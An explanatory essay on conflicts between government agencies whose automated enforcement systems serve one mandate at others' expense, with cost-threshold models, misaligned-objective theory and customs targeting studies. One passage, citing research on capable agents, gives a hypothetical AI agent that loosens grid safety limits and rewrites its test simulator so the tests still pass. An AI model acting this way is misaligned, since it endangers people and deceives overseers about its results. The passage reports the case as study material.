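# When one agency's AI pursues its mandate at the expense of another's

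## Why agencies of one government pursue conflicting goals

In April 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give home addresses from its files to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully. The IRS had for decades encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns, and had told them that the returns were confidential. Giving ICE addresses that help it make arrests may therefore lead some of these immigrants to stop filing returns and paying taxes.

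An agency is any government body with its own staff, budget and legal duties, such as a department, a customs service or a tax authority. Its mandate is the set of goals and powers that law or government gives it. Governments write mandates one at a time, often decades apart, and nobody checks that they all fit together. An agency pursuing its mandate may create outside costs, which fall on other agencies' goals or on the public and never appear in the agency's own results.

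### The software that carries out a mandate

Agencies cannot check everybody, so they have always had to choose whom to check. An automated enforcement system is software that selects people, goods or payments for checks or penalties. The term covers four rather different techniques.

A fixed rule is a condition that somebody wrote down, such as "hold any payment to a bank account that opened last week". Anyone who reads the rule can explain why it applied to a case.

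Data matching compares records from two databases to find people who appear in both or whose records disagree. A welfare department may compare the income claimants reported with the income employers reported to the tax office. A disagreement can mean fraud, but it can also mean that a clerk typed a wrong digit, or that one file counts income by the year and the other by the fortnight.

A machine learning program derives its rule from old cases instead of having a person write it. Engineers give it thousands of these cases, each with a label such as "fraud" or "no fraud", and it adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits the labels. It then gives each new case a risk score, which estimates how likely the case is to involve error, fraud or danger. The old cases are the ones that inspectors chose to open, so the inspectors' habits carry over into the scores.

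A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a large amount of text to continue a passage word by word. An official can paste in a grant description, ask whether the grant breaks a policy, and get a fluent answer with a reason. This needs no labelled cases and almost no preparation, but the answer may change with the wording of the question.

Agencies mix these techniques, and people set the threshold, the score above which the agency acts on a case, and decide whether a flag leads to a phone call or a frozen account. False positives, which are cases the system flags wrongly, can outnumber correct flags even when the system looks accurate. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims contain an error. A system that flags 80 percent of those and only 5 percent of the sound claims produces 800 correct flags and 4,950 false positives. A lower threshold would find more of the errors but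 also add more false positives.

### Government as bargaining

Political scientists were studying why agencies collide decades before this software existed. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Graham Allison (1968) observed that most people explain a country's actions as if the country were a single rational person. They ask, for example, what the Soviet Union hoped to gain by putting missiles in Cuba. Allison called this approach Model I and added two others. In Model II, a government's actions are the outputs of large organizations following standard procedures, so the analyst looks for routines that already existed. In Model III, they are the outcomes of bargaining among players with different goals and different amounts of power.

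Allison explained the difference with a chess game. A spectator who sees only the board assumes that one player is following one plan. After a few games, the spectator might suspect that a loose alliance of organizations is playing, each moving its own pieces by its own routine, or that several players share the pieces and bargain over each move. In Allison's example, the black rook contributes to the loss of a black knight. Black gains nothing in return, but the rook becomes the main guard of the palace on its side of the board.

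In the case of the IRS addresses, an analyst using Model I would ask what the United States hoped to gain by trading tax compliance for arrests. Under Model II, the analyst would examine the IRS's existing procedure for handling requests from law enforcement. Under Model III, the analyst would examine which officials wanted the data, which did not, and what each side could do to the other. Allison restricted his essay to foreign affairs but noted that analysts in other policy fields use similar models. Research that grew out of the third model is called bureaucratic politics, and it studies government decisions as the result of bargaining among agencies with different interests.

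Auburn University's *Bureaucratic politics*, a short reference entry, says that agencies want money, staff and freedom from interference, and usually lobby for wider responsibilities to get them. Morton Halperin, who served in three presidential administrations, was less cynical. Center for American Progress' *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* summarizes his book, first published in 1974, as arguing that agencies and individuals have interests to preserve and promote, and that conflicts among these interests heavily influence policy. Halperin used the word "essence" for the dominant group's view of what its agency is for. Air Force officers saw theirs as flying combat aircraft, and ranked transporting the Army's troops far lower. Officials who hold such a view can sincerely believe that what is good for the agency is good for the country. The shortest statement of the idea is "where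 you stand depends on where you sit", known as Miles's law after Rufus Miles, a career official in the federal budget office.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson concluded that agencies fight over turf mainly to protect their autonomy. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), as Biber recounts in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), Wilson described how the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings to the detriment of drug distribution and other organized crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug work carried a risk of corruption and scandal. A bureau that wanted only a bigger budget would have taken the drug cases. In Wilson's view, agencies want tasks their people know how to do, with few rivals, and they may well turn down work that would make them larger.

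### How much the bargaining account explains

It is less clear whether this adds up to a theory. Allison expanded his essay into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), which became standard reading. Bendor and Hammond, in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), admired its ambition but criticized its logic. They complained that readers cannot tell what the models assume, for instance whether the bargainers are perfectly rational or have ordinary human limits, and so cannot tell which assumptions the explanations depend on. They called Model III "an analytical kitchen sink" because it has room for everything down to each official's personality. Even Miles's law, which the book lists among its propositions, does not follow from the premise that officials bargain. Some important players do not "sit" anywhere, and in the missile crisis the secretary of defense began as a relative dove while many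 of his uniformed subordinates were hawks. Barton Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the revised edition of 1999 left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

The objection most relevant to conflicts between agencies concerns hierarchy. A president appoints the heads of the agencies and can dismiss them, so why would a president bargain with them? Bendor and Hammond found two possible reasons in the older literature. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, above all in Congress, who can make trouble for the president, or they may know more than the president does. But superior knowledge seldom leads to open bargaining, since an official who benefits from the president's ignorance does better to keep quiet about it. Bendor and Hammond also cite a 1975 empirical test by the political scientist Wilfrid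 Kohl, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely where the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it.

When one agency's software damages another agency's work, it may be that nobody with authority over both agencies noticed. It is just as possible that someone with that authority noticed and preferred the outcome, in which case what looks like a turf fight is really a policy. Better reporting can help if officials were unaware of the damage, but it won't change a deliberate choice, which people have to contest in politics or in court.

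Bendor and Hammond also separate conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs, a distinction they think Allison blurred. Officials who want the same thing can still disagree bitterly about how to get it, but evidence can help resolve these disagreements. For example, a decent study could settle how many immigrants stop filing tax returns once they hear that ICE can get their addresses. Somebody would still have to decide how many lost returns an arrest is worth, because that is a question about goals, which no study will answer.

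### Why merging agencies does not end the conflict

Merging agencies that disagree does not necessarily end their disagreements. The political scientist Warner Schilling made this point about plans to reorganize the US military after the Second World War, and Bendor and Hammond revive it. One proposal would have replaced the land, sea and air forces with three commands, for limited war, all-out war and continental defense. The Air Force and the Navy were then arguing over whether to launch nuclear strikes from land or from sea, and that argument would have moved inside the all-out war command. An argument inside the Air Force, over how to divide resources between its tactical and strategic forces, would have become a dispute between two commands. By changing who argued with whom, and in front of which superior, the reorganization might well have changed the outcomes, but all the disagreements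 would have remained.

Biber, a legal scholar, explains what tends to happen when a single agency has conflicting goals. He treats Congress as a principal, a party that delegates a task, and the agency as its agent. Congress gives the agency several goals and rewards or punishes it according to what Congress can observe. Goals are complements if work on one makes the others easier, and substitutes if it makes them harder. When two goals are substitutes and only one is easy to measure, the agency works too much on the measurable one and too little on the other. This can happen even if the staff are neither lazy nor beholden to an industry and want exactly what Congress wants, as long as Congress cannot be sure that they do and has to rely on its measurements.

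His main case is the US Forest Service, which began with a mandate to protect watersheds and produce timber. In 1960 Congress added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish to its statutory goals, and in 1976 it added explicit duties to maintain the diversity of species and protect the soil. Logging in the national forests still reached historic highs in the 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that felling old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the Service was slow even to collect information about the bird. In a 1990 survey, its own employees described it as heavily focused on timber, which is easier to count than owls.

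Biber accepts much of the argument that the Forest Service was doing what it was told, since President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled its money both pressed for more timber. But he also points to causes inside the agency: the professional training of its staff, the way it socialized newcomers, and what employees believed their colleagues valued. A political order to cut more trees does not fully explain the agency's reluctance to find out about owls.

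Splitting an agency looks better on this analysis. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 2002 it split the Immigration and Naturalization Service into three agencies, including ICE, on the argument that serving immigrants and enforcing the law against them interfered with each other. A single mission helps an agency recruit and motivate people, and a split makes one agency responsible for the neglected goal. But Biber thinks splitting works only in a narrow range of cases. He calls the idea of separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land "just plain silly", because each would constantly be in the others' way. They would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would face the same multiple goals that the split was meant to remove.

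Two agencies with distinct missions can both want to use the same tax record, and one agency's use can undermine the other's.

### The case for separate mandates

Economists have nonetheless found good reasons for a government to give its agencies conflicting goals. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) asks why governments are divided into ministries that each serve a particular interest, with none responsible for maximizing the general welfare. The labor ministry defends wage earners, the industry ministry promotes industry, and the environment ministry protects the environment.

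His answer, from joint work with Mathias Dewatripont, concerns how a government gets information. Suppose a government must favor cause A, favor cause B or split the difference, and it asks one neutral official to look for evidence on both sides. Evidence is hard to describe in advance, so the government often cannot reward the official for finding it and has to base the reward on the final decision. But the government splits the difference both when the official finds strong evidence for each cause and when he finds nothing because he never looked, so rewarding that outcome would also reward idleness. If the official instead earns a reward only when the decision favors one side, he loses it by finding good evidence for the other side.

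Suppose each search has a 40 percent chance of turning up evidence, independently of the other. An official who looks only for A's evidence earns the reward 40 percent of the time. If he looks on both sides, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search doubles his work but adds only eight percentage points to his chance of a reward. At a success rate of 50 percent it adds nothing, and above that it lowers his chance.

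The government could instead appoint an advocate for each cause and reward each one when the decision goes his way. B never wins if its advocate stays idle, but if he searches, B wins whenever he finds something and his rival does not, which happens 24 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.6). His search is worth three times as much to him as the second search was to the neutral official, so a much smaller reward will get him to do it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) later published the full argument in *Advocates*. It amounts to defending biased ministries on the same grounds as opposing lawyers in court.

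Tirole also argues that narrow missions help a government keep its commitments. When a public enterprise overspends on a large project, a government that weighs all the benefits will often pay to finish it anyway, since the money already spent is gone. Managers who foresee this have little reason to control costs. If control instead passes to a finance ministry that cares mostly about the budget when the enterprise overspends, the threat to stop the project becomes believable. This works only if the prime minister does not step in and weigh all the goals together again.

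Martin Landau, writing in *Public Administration Review* in 1969, defended having several agencies do the same job. His essay begins with a pilot who landed safely with a damaged rudder because other features of the aircraft could compensate. Landau attributed an airliner's reliability to its many redundancies. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he also argued that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, because it would have nothing to compare its results with.

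Having several teams work separately on one problem can greatly raise the chance of success, and the US Navy arranged this for a key component of its Polaris missile. In the formula Bendor and Hammond give, if each of n teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Three teams that each have an even chance of failure give the Navy an 87.5 percent chance of success. The formula holds only if the teams fail independently, and two agencies using the same faulty wage file will make the same mistake. It also treats p as given. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work took the agencies' behavior for granted in this way. In his model, the agencies choose how hard to work and may want a different policy from their superior's, so one can leave the job to the other.

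Both defenses work only if someone hears the agencies' arguments. Tirole assumes that the decision-maker will choose the best policy given the evidence the advocates produce, which he admits is "a strong assumption". An advocate can also withhold evidence that hurts his case, as a defense lawyer does, so the opposing side needs some way to find it. This is hard with an automated enforcement system, because the agency that runs it usually holds the figures on its false positives and sees no reason to disclose them. The head of a tax agency can't argue against a data request, or a minister of education against a threshold, without knowing that it exists. Even once they know, someone with authority over both agencies has to hear the argument, preferably before the system has processed many cases.

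## How optimizing one agency's measure moves costs onto others

An agency can damage other agencies' goals even when each of its decisions is correct, judged by its own gains and costs, as a small model shows. In the model, an intervention is any check or penalty. The agency gains g from an intervention if the case contains the error, fraud or danger it was looking for, and nothing otherwise. Every intervention costs the agency c, mostly in staff time, and imposes an outside cost e on other agencies or the public, such as a delayed shipment.

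An agency that pursues a case with probability p of being correct can expect to gain pg − c. This is positive when p is above c/g, so an agency that counts only its own gains and costs will use c/g as its threshold. The government as a whole, counting costs to the public, can expect pg − c − e, so it gains only when p is above the joint threshold, (c + e)/g. The agency's interests conflict with the government's only when p falls between the two thresholds, a range e/g wide.

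Suppose a correct intervention is worth $1,000 to the agency, and each intervention costs others $300. While clerks open every case by hand, an intervention costs the agency $200, so it acts whenever the chance of being correct is above 20 percent, although the government as a whole gains only above 50 percent. The agency then buys software that picks the cases and sends the letters. Its cost per intervention falls to $20, which lowers its own threshold to 2 percent and the joint threshold to 32 percent. The range in which the agency gains but the government as a whole loses is still 30 points wide, but it now covers much lower probabilities. There are usually many more cases at those probabilities, because most people who file a tax return or import goods have done nothing wrong.

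Suppose the agency's files contain 200 cases with a 60 percent chance of error, 500 with a 40 percent chance and 10,000 with a 5 percent chance, and the rest are almost certainly sound.

| | Before automation | After automation | After automation, at the joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 20% | 2% | 32% |
| Interventions | 700 | 10,700 | 700 |
| Agency's net gain | $180,000 | $606,000 | $306,000 |
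| Outside cost | $210,000 | $3,210,000 | $210,000 |
| Result for the whole government | −$30,000 | −$2,604,000 | +$96,000 |

The agency's own results more than triple, and its managers will probably call the project a success. Of the 10,000 new letters, 9,500 go to people who made no error. The new letters earn the agency $300,000 and cost everyone else $3 million. At the joint threshold, the same software would have turned the government's small loss into a gain.

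The software in this example works perfectly, in that 5 percent of the cases it rates as 5 percent likely to contain an error do contain one. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) distinguish the harm AI does when it fails from the harm it does when it works "too well" as a tool for one purpose. They imagine a state that uses AI to adjust its tax policy until economic inequality falls. They think such a system is possible but would crowd out other political values even if it did exactly what its designers intended.

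The result depends partly on who bears the outside cost. If e falls only on people whom the agency flags wrongly, the joint threshold becomes (c + e)/(g + e). In the example, it would fall from about 38 percent to about 25, and the band would widen from about 18 points to 23. An intervention can also help others, as when a customs check turns up evidence that the tax authority can use. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025), a theoretical paper on when decision-makers should explore alternatives, includes both uncompensated costs to others, such as inspection time, and the value of information that spills over to them. If the spillovers exceed the costs, e is effectively negative and the agency intervenes too little.

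### When better prediction helps everyone

So far automation has made interventions cheaper. If it only improves predictions and the number of interventions stays fixed, the cost to others falls. Suppose a port's inspectors can open 1,000 containers a month, and new software raises the share of opened containers that have a problem from 10 to 40 percent. The inspectors now open 600 problem-free containers a month instead of 900. If each of these inspections costs an importer $300, the monthly total falls from $270,000 to $180,000.

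If the delay costs $300 whether or not the container is sound, the total stays at $300,000, but the outside cost per correct find falls from $3,000 to $750. An agency that needs only 100 finds a month could stop after 250 inspections and cut the total to $75,000.

What limits the number of interventions therefore matters a great deal. Physical inspections need people, and hiring them is slow. A letter, a payment freeze or a cancelled permit needs almost no staff once the software is running, so the agency's threshold for acting is the only limit left. Many projects both improve prediction and make action easier, so their net effect depends on how far the agency lowers its threshold.

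### Why an agency attends to what its superiors can measure

The threshold model assumes that the agency ignores e. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) shows how the rewards a superior offers can lead an agent to neglect something the superior values, which is the logic behind Biber's account of the Forest Service. The paper's opening example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

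In the simplest version of their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks, and the superior can measure only the first. The best reward for each unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the superior, and k is the effort the agent takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. R grows with the noise in the measure and the agent's dislike of risk. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 1, an extra hour on thinking skills is worth 2, and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking skills. The numerator is then zero, so the school should pay nothing for test scores, however accurate the tests are.

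Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that sometimes the best contract has no bonus at all, even for a worker who does not mind risk. In their example, a builder is renovating a house, and the owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he takes care. The job is worthless without care. The builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, but he can shift his effort freely between punctuality and care, so any bonus for punctuality leads him to take no care.

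Recovered money, arrests and closed cases bring public agencies praise and larger budgets, even though agencies seldom work on commission. The theory fits best when one agency is responsible for both goals. It fits less well when the second goal belongs to someone else, because the damage in the model comes from neglect. When an agency's software sends 10,000 letters, the letters themselves do the damage, and they would do it even if the agency had unlimited staff. The builder on a fixed fee is also happy to divide his effort however the owner prefers, whereas officials who believe in their agency's mission care how they divide theirs, so weaker rewards may hardly change what they do.

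### Goals missing from a machine's objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell replaced the human agent with a machine that pursues an incomplete objective without limit. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so the machine eventually has to reduce some to increase others, and nothing in its objective protects the ones it omits. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

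The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 16, and the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources toward these two, the total can rise as high as 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, which leaves a total of about 14.1, less than at the start.

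Optimizing an incomplete objective does not always cause a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem requires that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each increase in an attribute adds less value per unit of resources than the last. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. If it can fall far enough, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually brings total value below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses.

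For a public agency, the omitted attributes are the goals of other agencies, and the shared resources include travelers' time and taxpayers' willingness to cooperate, which several agencies use up without tracking how much they use. The assumption of limitless optimization fits less well, because in the threshold model the agency stops at c/g, where further interventions bring it no net gain. But as c approaches zero, so does the threshold, and the agency intervenes in nearly every case, which brings it closer to the theorem's assumptions.

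Unlike the machine, agencies also have their goals changed repeatedly by courts, budgets and elections. Some omitted goals have a tolerable minimum, in which case disaster does not follow from the theorem, and some goals support each other. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the published meta-review, NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), called the results interesting but raised a concern about how far they apply to current real-world settings.

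In a follow-up, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extended the argument to much more capable systems. They studied a system that receives a fixed objective about outcomes and learns enough about the world to pursue it expertly. They compared it with a system that acts at random, which is useless but mostly harmless, since causing a great disaster takes competence. They proved that the designer must supply at least D/a bits of information about what people want to keep the expert system's results above a chosen safety level. Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the system could bring about any one outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. They estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to describe millions or billions of outcomes because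 most would turn out to be unattainable.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another, and the researchers relax this assumption only in part. Their result also applies more to AI agents that plan than to a program that scores benefit claims for risk, because such a program cannot invent a strategy. They do find that weaker optimization can leave people better off than random action, which they call "Goldilocks' Law".

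### What automation adds to ordinary rivalry

Government agencies can work against each other even without AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of a 2010 campaign in which the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese to support the dairy industry. The Food and Drug Administration was meanwhile urging them to eat less saturated fat, and therefore less cheese. Hendrycks notes that the two agencies counteracted each other even though they belonged to the same government. He expects the same of AI agents, where one with the right goal may still fail because others are pursuing different goals.

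Both cheese campaigns were public, however, and neither could freeze a person's bank account. The most important difference with automated enforcement is probably the fall in c. In the invented example, the $200 cost of a clerk's work kept 10,000 people from receiving a letter, although nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Software removes that protection as a side effect of cutting the cost.

AI's scale and speed make mistakes harder to contain. A clerk who misunderstands the rules mishandles only her own cases, and a colleague may notice, but a badly chosen threshold affects every case in the country on the same day, and thousands of letters can go out before the first complaint arrives. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracies provide stability partly because they are slow, and partly because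 officials with different moral outlooks interpret vague instructions, question bad ones and occasionally blow the whistle. Tools that let an agency carry out orders faster and more completely can weaken these safeguards. Schmitz and Bryson think agencies can avoid this if they keep enough staff, with enough variety and autonomy.

In automation's favour, Mökander and Schroeder cite an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that it promotes freedom and equality by making citizens less dependent on the arbitrary will of individual officials. An applicant who has met a prejudiced clerk may well prefer the software. But Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the discretion moves to the people who choose the data, labels and criteria or who buy the system. Another agency that wants to object has to reach those people, often before there is any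 case to complain about.

The agency also usually holds the only figures on its system's errors. Cofone and Strandburg expect that it will therefore tend to spend too much on avoiding the errors people will blame it for, and too little on the rest. If a judge releases a defendant who then reoffends, newspapers will report it, whereas unnecessary detentions are common and attract little notice. Similarly, an enforcement agency is more likely to be blamed for the fraud it misses than for the legitimate cases it flags.

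### Remedies inside the objective

The most direct remedy is to charge the agency for e. With a charge of $300 per intervention, the automated agency pays $320 instead of $20, and its threshold rises to 32 percent, the same as the joint threshold. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), which concerns defects in the work that employees produce with AI, shows that when auditors catch only some of the damage, the fine times the chance of detection must equal the damage. If auditors find one case in four, $300 of damage calls for a fine of $1,200. The proof assumes a fixed chance of detection, a risk-neutral employee, and a fine that can be collected. The last assumption is doubtful for a public agency, which may ask the treasury for a larger budget to cover its fines.

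A government could instead cap the number of interventions. In the invented example, a cap of 700 works as well as the charge, because the agency would use its allowance on the cases with the highest risk scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general reason for such limits. When a superior cannot measure performance well enough to reward it, the superior can forbid competing activities instead, which is how they explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies. However, the right cap also depends on e and changes when fraud becomes more or less common.

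Another option is to add the second goal as a constraint. A customs service could maximize the duties it recovers, provided that 95 percent of shipments clear the port within a day. Nobody has to state how much revenue is worth giving up to avoid delay, although choosing 95 percent rather than 90 implies an amount. A constraint protects only the goals that somebody thought to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that a strong optimizer will sacrifice the others when doing so improves its measure. Mökander and Schroeder still see a political advantage in having to write the list, since explicit goals are open to public debate, unlike an official's habits.

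The last remedy limits how far the system may move the world from its present state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system holds every omitted attribute constant, and its objective weights the included attributes as people do, then any gain on that objective is a real gain. They admit that this is difficult because nobody knows every attribute to hold constant. Alternatively, people can revise the objective at regular intervals to include the attributes that matter most at the time. This helps only if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

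An agency could apply the same idea by lowering its threshold from 20 percent to 18, then waiting for complaints and other agencies' figures before deciding whether to go further. But the agency would be assuming that its starting threshold was acceptable. In the invented example, the old threshold of 20 percent was already well below the joint threshold of 50, so a rule against change would have preserved the damage the old threshold was causing.

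### The difficulty of measuring e

All of these remedies work better when somebody knows roughly how large e is, but e is hard to estimate. The harm it measures is scattered among people who keep no common records. Some of it consists of things that do not happen, such as a tax return that nobody files. It may also grow faster than the number of interventions, if people tolerate an occasional check but stop cooperating once checks become routine. The agencies that know the most have reasons to bias their estimates, since the intervening agency benefits from a low figure and the complaining agency from a high one. When the harm is a loss of liberty, many people would deny that it can be expressed in money at all.

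Cofone and Strandburg propose that agencies start by publishing an error profile, which gives the rates of false positives and missed cases and shows how both differ between social groups. They argue that these figures neither help people cheat the system nor reveal trade secrets, and that an agency with a lopsided profile should have to justify itself or disclose more. An error profile shows how often the agency intervenes wrongly, but not what each wrong intervention costs. It is also easiest to compute for systems that sort cases into categories, so for language models Cofone and Strandburg suggest substitutes such as accuracy audits.

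A rough estimate of e is often enough. An intervention stops benefiting the government as a whole once e exceeds pg − c. With the automated system in the invented example, that limit is $580 for a case with a 60 percent chance of error, but only $30 for a case with a 5 percent chance. A critic could probably make the case against the 10,000 letters by showing that answering one takes an afternoon, without proving that each one costs other people $300.

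## Customs targeting: revenue against trade

Customs inspections delay goods, and economists have estimated the cost. A customs service collects duty, keeps out dangerous or forbidden goods, and is supposed to let everything else through quickly. Duhaut notes in *Government Analytics Using Customs Data* that progress on one of these goals can undermine another. Fewer inspections mean faster crossings, but also more mistakes in classifying and taxing goods. Customs and import duties bring in about 3.8 percent of state revenue in high-income countries and 20 percent in low-income ones, so poorer governments have more reason to put collection first.

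Other bodies care more about speed. Commerce ministries want exports to grow, and exporters often need imported materials. Ports want containers to leave because they take up space, and importers pay for storage while they wait. The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, also commits members to concentrate their checks on high-risk goods and speed up the release of the rest, as far as they can.

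Duhaut cites a 2010 study by Djankov, Freund and Pham, who estimated that each extra day of delay before shipment reduces trade by more than 1 percent, and by more for perishable goods. A country that exports $10 billion a year would lose more than $100 million for each added day. The estimate is for exports, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of holding an import.

### From declaration to release

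An importer or broker first files a declaration listing the goods, their quantity, origin and value, and the tax the importer thinks is due. Software then assesses the risk and recommends a channel. Goods in the green channel pass without a check. In the yellow channel, an officer reads the invoice and other documents, and in the red channel, officers scan or open the container. An inspector can overrule the recommendation and can also correct the declared product code, origin or value, which changes the tax. Customs releases the goods once the importer has paid.

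The thresholds between the channels largely determine how much trade is delayed at customs. In the year to June 2025, Pakistan sent 46 percent of import declarations through green, 18 percent through yellow and 36 percent through red, according to *Pakistan Customs Risk Management System*, a presentation by Merchant, the director of its customs risk unit. Many customs services inspect only 1 to 5 percent.

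### What a targeting model maximizes

Brazil's customs service has used a machine learning system called SISAM since August 2014. *Brazil's new integrated risk management solutions* (Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho, 2018) explains that SISAM learns which patterns go with errors from past declarations that were inspected. It also learns what is typical from uninspected declarations, so it can detect when a description does not fit its product code or when a company buys something unusual for its line of business.

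For each item in a new declaration, SISAM estimates the probability of about 30 types of error and the tax that would be due if each plausible alternative replaced a suspicious entry. It combines the two into an expected return for every possible inspection. If an item has a 20 percent chance of carrying the wrong product code, and the right code would add $5,000 in tax, the expected return is $1,000. An item with a 60 percent chance of an error worth $500 has an expected return of $300, so it ranks lower even though it is three times as likely to be wrong.

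The calculation also covers administrative requirements such as import licences, but Coutinho and Jambeiro Filho mention no cost for the importer's wait. In the threshold model's terms, SISAM estimates p and g carefully and leaves out e. Officers make the final decision, and SISAM explains its suggestions to them in ordinary language. By 2018 its suggestions accounted for 30 percent of their decisions to check a transaction.

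In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) used a model called DATE, which predicts whether a declaration is fraudulent and how much extra revenue an inspection would raise. They judged it mainly by revenue, because that mattered most to the developing countries they dealt with. A ranking by revenue gives little weight to an unsafe toy on which the importer paid the right duty, and none to a factory that has to stop because a part is waiting for inspection.

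### Why some checks should be random

Customs usually learns whether a declaration was honest only if somebody inspects the goods. If a model picks every inspection, its new training data therefore covers only goods it already rated as suspicious. If smugglers switch to a country of origin with no record of offences, the model gives their goods a low score, nobody opens the containers, and the fraud never enters the training data.

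Kim and colleagues used import records from three unnamed African countries to test how much this matters. These countries had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew what each inspection would have found. DATE started with one month of data, chose the inspections each week, and learned from the results, while the inspection rate fell from 100 percent to 10 percent. A second version used DATE to choose nine-tenths of the inspections and chose the rest at random. The table gives the extra revenue each version raised, as a share of the maximum possible from inspecting 10 percent of declarations.

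| Country | DATE alone | DATE with 10% random checks |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The random checks covered only 1 percent of all declarations. In countries M and N they made little difference, but in country T they more than tripled the revenue. Trade there had shifted, with a new country rapidly replacing the two main suppliers of one class of goods. The researchers also tried more sophisticated ways to choose the exploratory checks, but in country T random selection did nearly as well as the best of these, which reached 57.7 percent.

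Random checks also help customs find out what it is missing. In Merchant's figures for 2024–25, red-channel checks added 19.4 percent to the tax and yellow-channel checks added 2.0 percent. The green channel added nothing, because officers let its goods through unchecked. Opening a random sample of those goods would give an estimate of the lost revenue.

SISAM also reduces the problem by ignoring an importer's own uninspected declarations when it assesses that importer (Jambeiro Filho, Coutinho and Morgero, 2024, *How Brazil transformed Customs control through artificial intelligence and other technologies*). Otherwise, the system would learn to treat an error as normal if the importer repeated it often enough. Ignoring these declarations does not, however, reveal what was in the uninspected containers.

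### Whether scoring can serve both goals

In *Revenue maximisation versus trade facilitation* (2019), Grigoriou argued that customs need not choose between the two goals. He used about 300,000 declarations from 2016 in an unnamed developing country, where customs had physically inspected around half and found offences in 5 percent of the inspected shipments. He scored each importer, product code, country of origin, port and type of business on its past offences. He then combined the scores into one using a probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. He fitted the model to the first half of the year and tested it on the second.

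The riskiest 30 percent of the inspected declarations contained 80 percent of the offences. In round numbers, customs made 150,000 inspections in a full year and caught 7,500 offences. Inspecting only the riskiest 45,000 declarations would have caught 6,000. The 105,000 inspections customs could have skipped found about one offence per 70 inspections.

Grigoriou also simulated moving inspections to high-scoring declarations that customs had released unchecked, and found that this could double the number of offences detected. He had to assume that these declarations contained offences as often as inspected ones with the same score. Officers may have chosen the inspected ones partly for reasons the score leaves out, such as a tip-off. The gain would then be smaller.

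The simulation counts offences rather than money, so the 1,500 missed offences might include the most expensive ones. It also omits clearance times and any change in importers' behavior when inspections become rarer. The paper gives the offence rate as 5 percent in one place and 10.8 percent in another without explaining the difference.

Grigoriou's model is simple by current standards, and better evidence comes from customs services that changed their practice. Duhaut describes a 2021 study by Fernandes, Hillberry and Alcántara of reforms in Albania that sharply cut physical inspections. Imports rose substantially, and the researchers found no compelling evidence that importers evaded more. Importers had the chance to respond to the reforms, but evasion is harder to detect when officers inspect less.

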